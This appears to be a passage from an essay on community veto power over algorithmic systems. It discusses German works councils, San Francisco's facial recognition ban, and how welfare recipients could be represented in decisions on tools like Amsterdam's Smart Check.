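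German workplaces already have a version of this arrangement. Employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides disagree, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council also has to approve guidelines for selecting new staff, including guidelines that AI produces, so it might be able to stop a supermarket's hiring tool. But the older applicants the tool rejects don't vote for the council, and their interests may differ from those of current employees.

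The hardest part of giving communities a veto is deciding who speaks for them. Elected politicians have a mandate, and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors used theirs in 2019 to bar city departments from using facial recognition. But welfare recipients are a small and often unpopular part of any electorate. An appointed council may know their lives better but has no mandate from them. The 22 teachers in Hawaiʻi could not speak for all Native Hawaiians either.

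Welfare recipients could elect their own representatives, who would hire an independent evaluator at the city's expense and could delay a system for a few months. The city council could overrule them only by a public vote. In Amsterdam, this would have forced elected politicians to answer the Participation Council's objection before the city tried Smart Check on real applicants.
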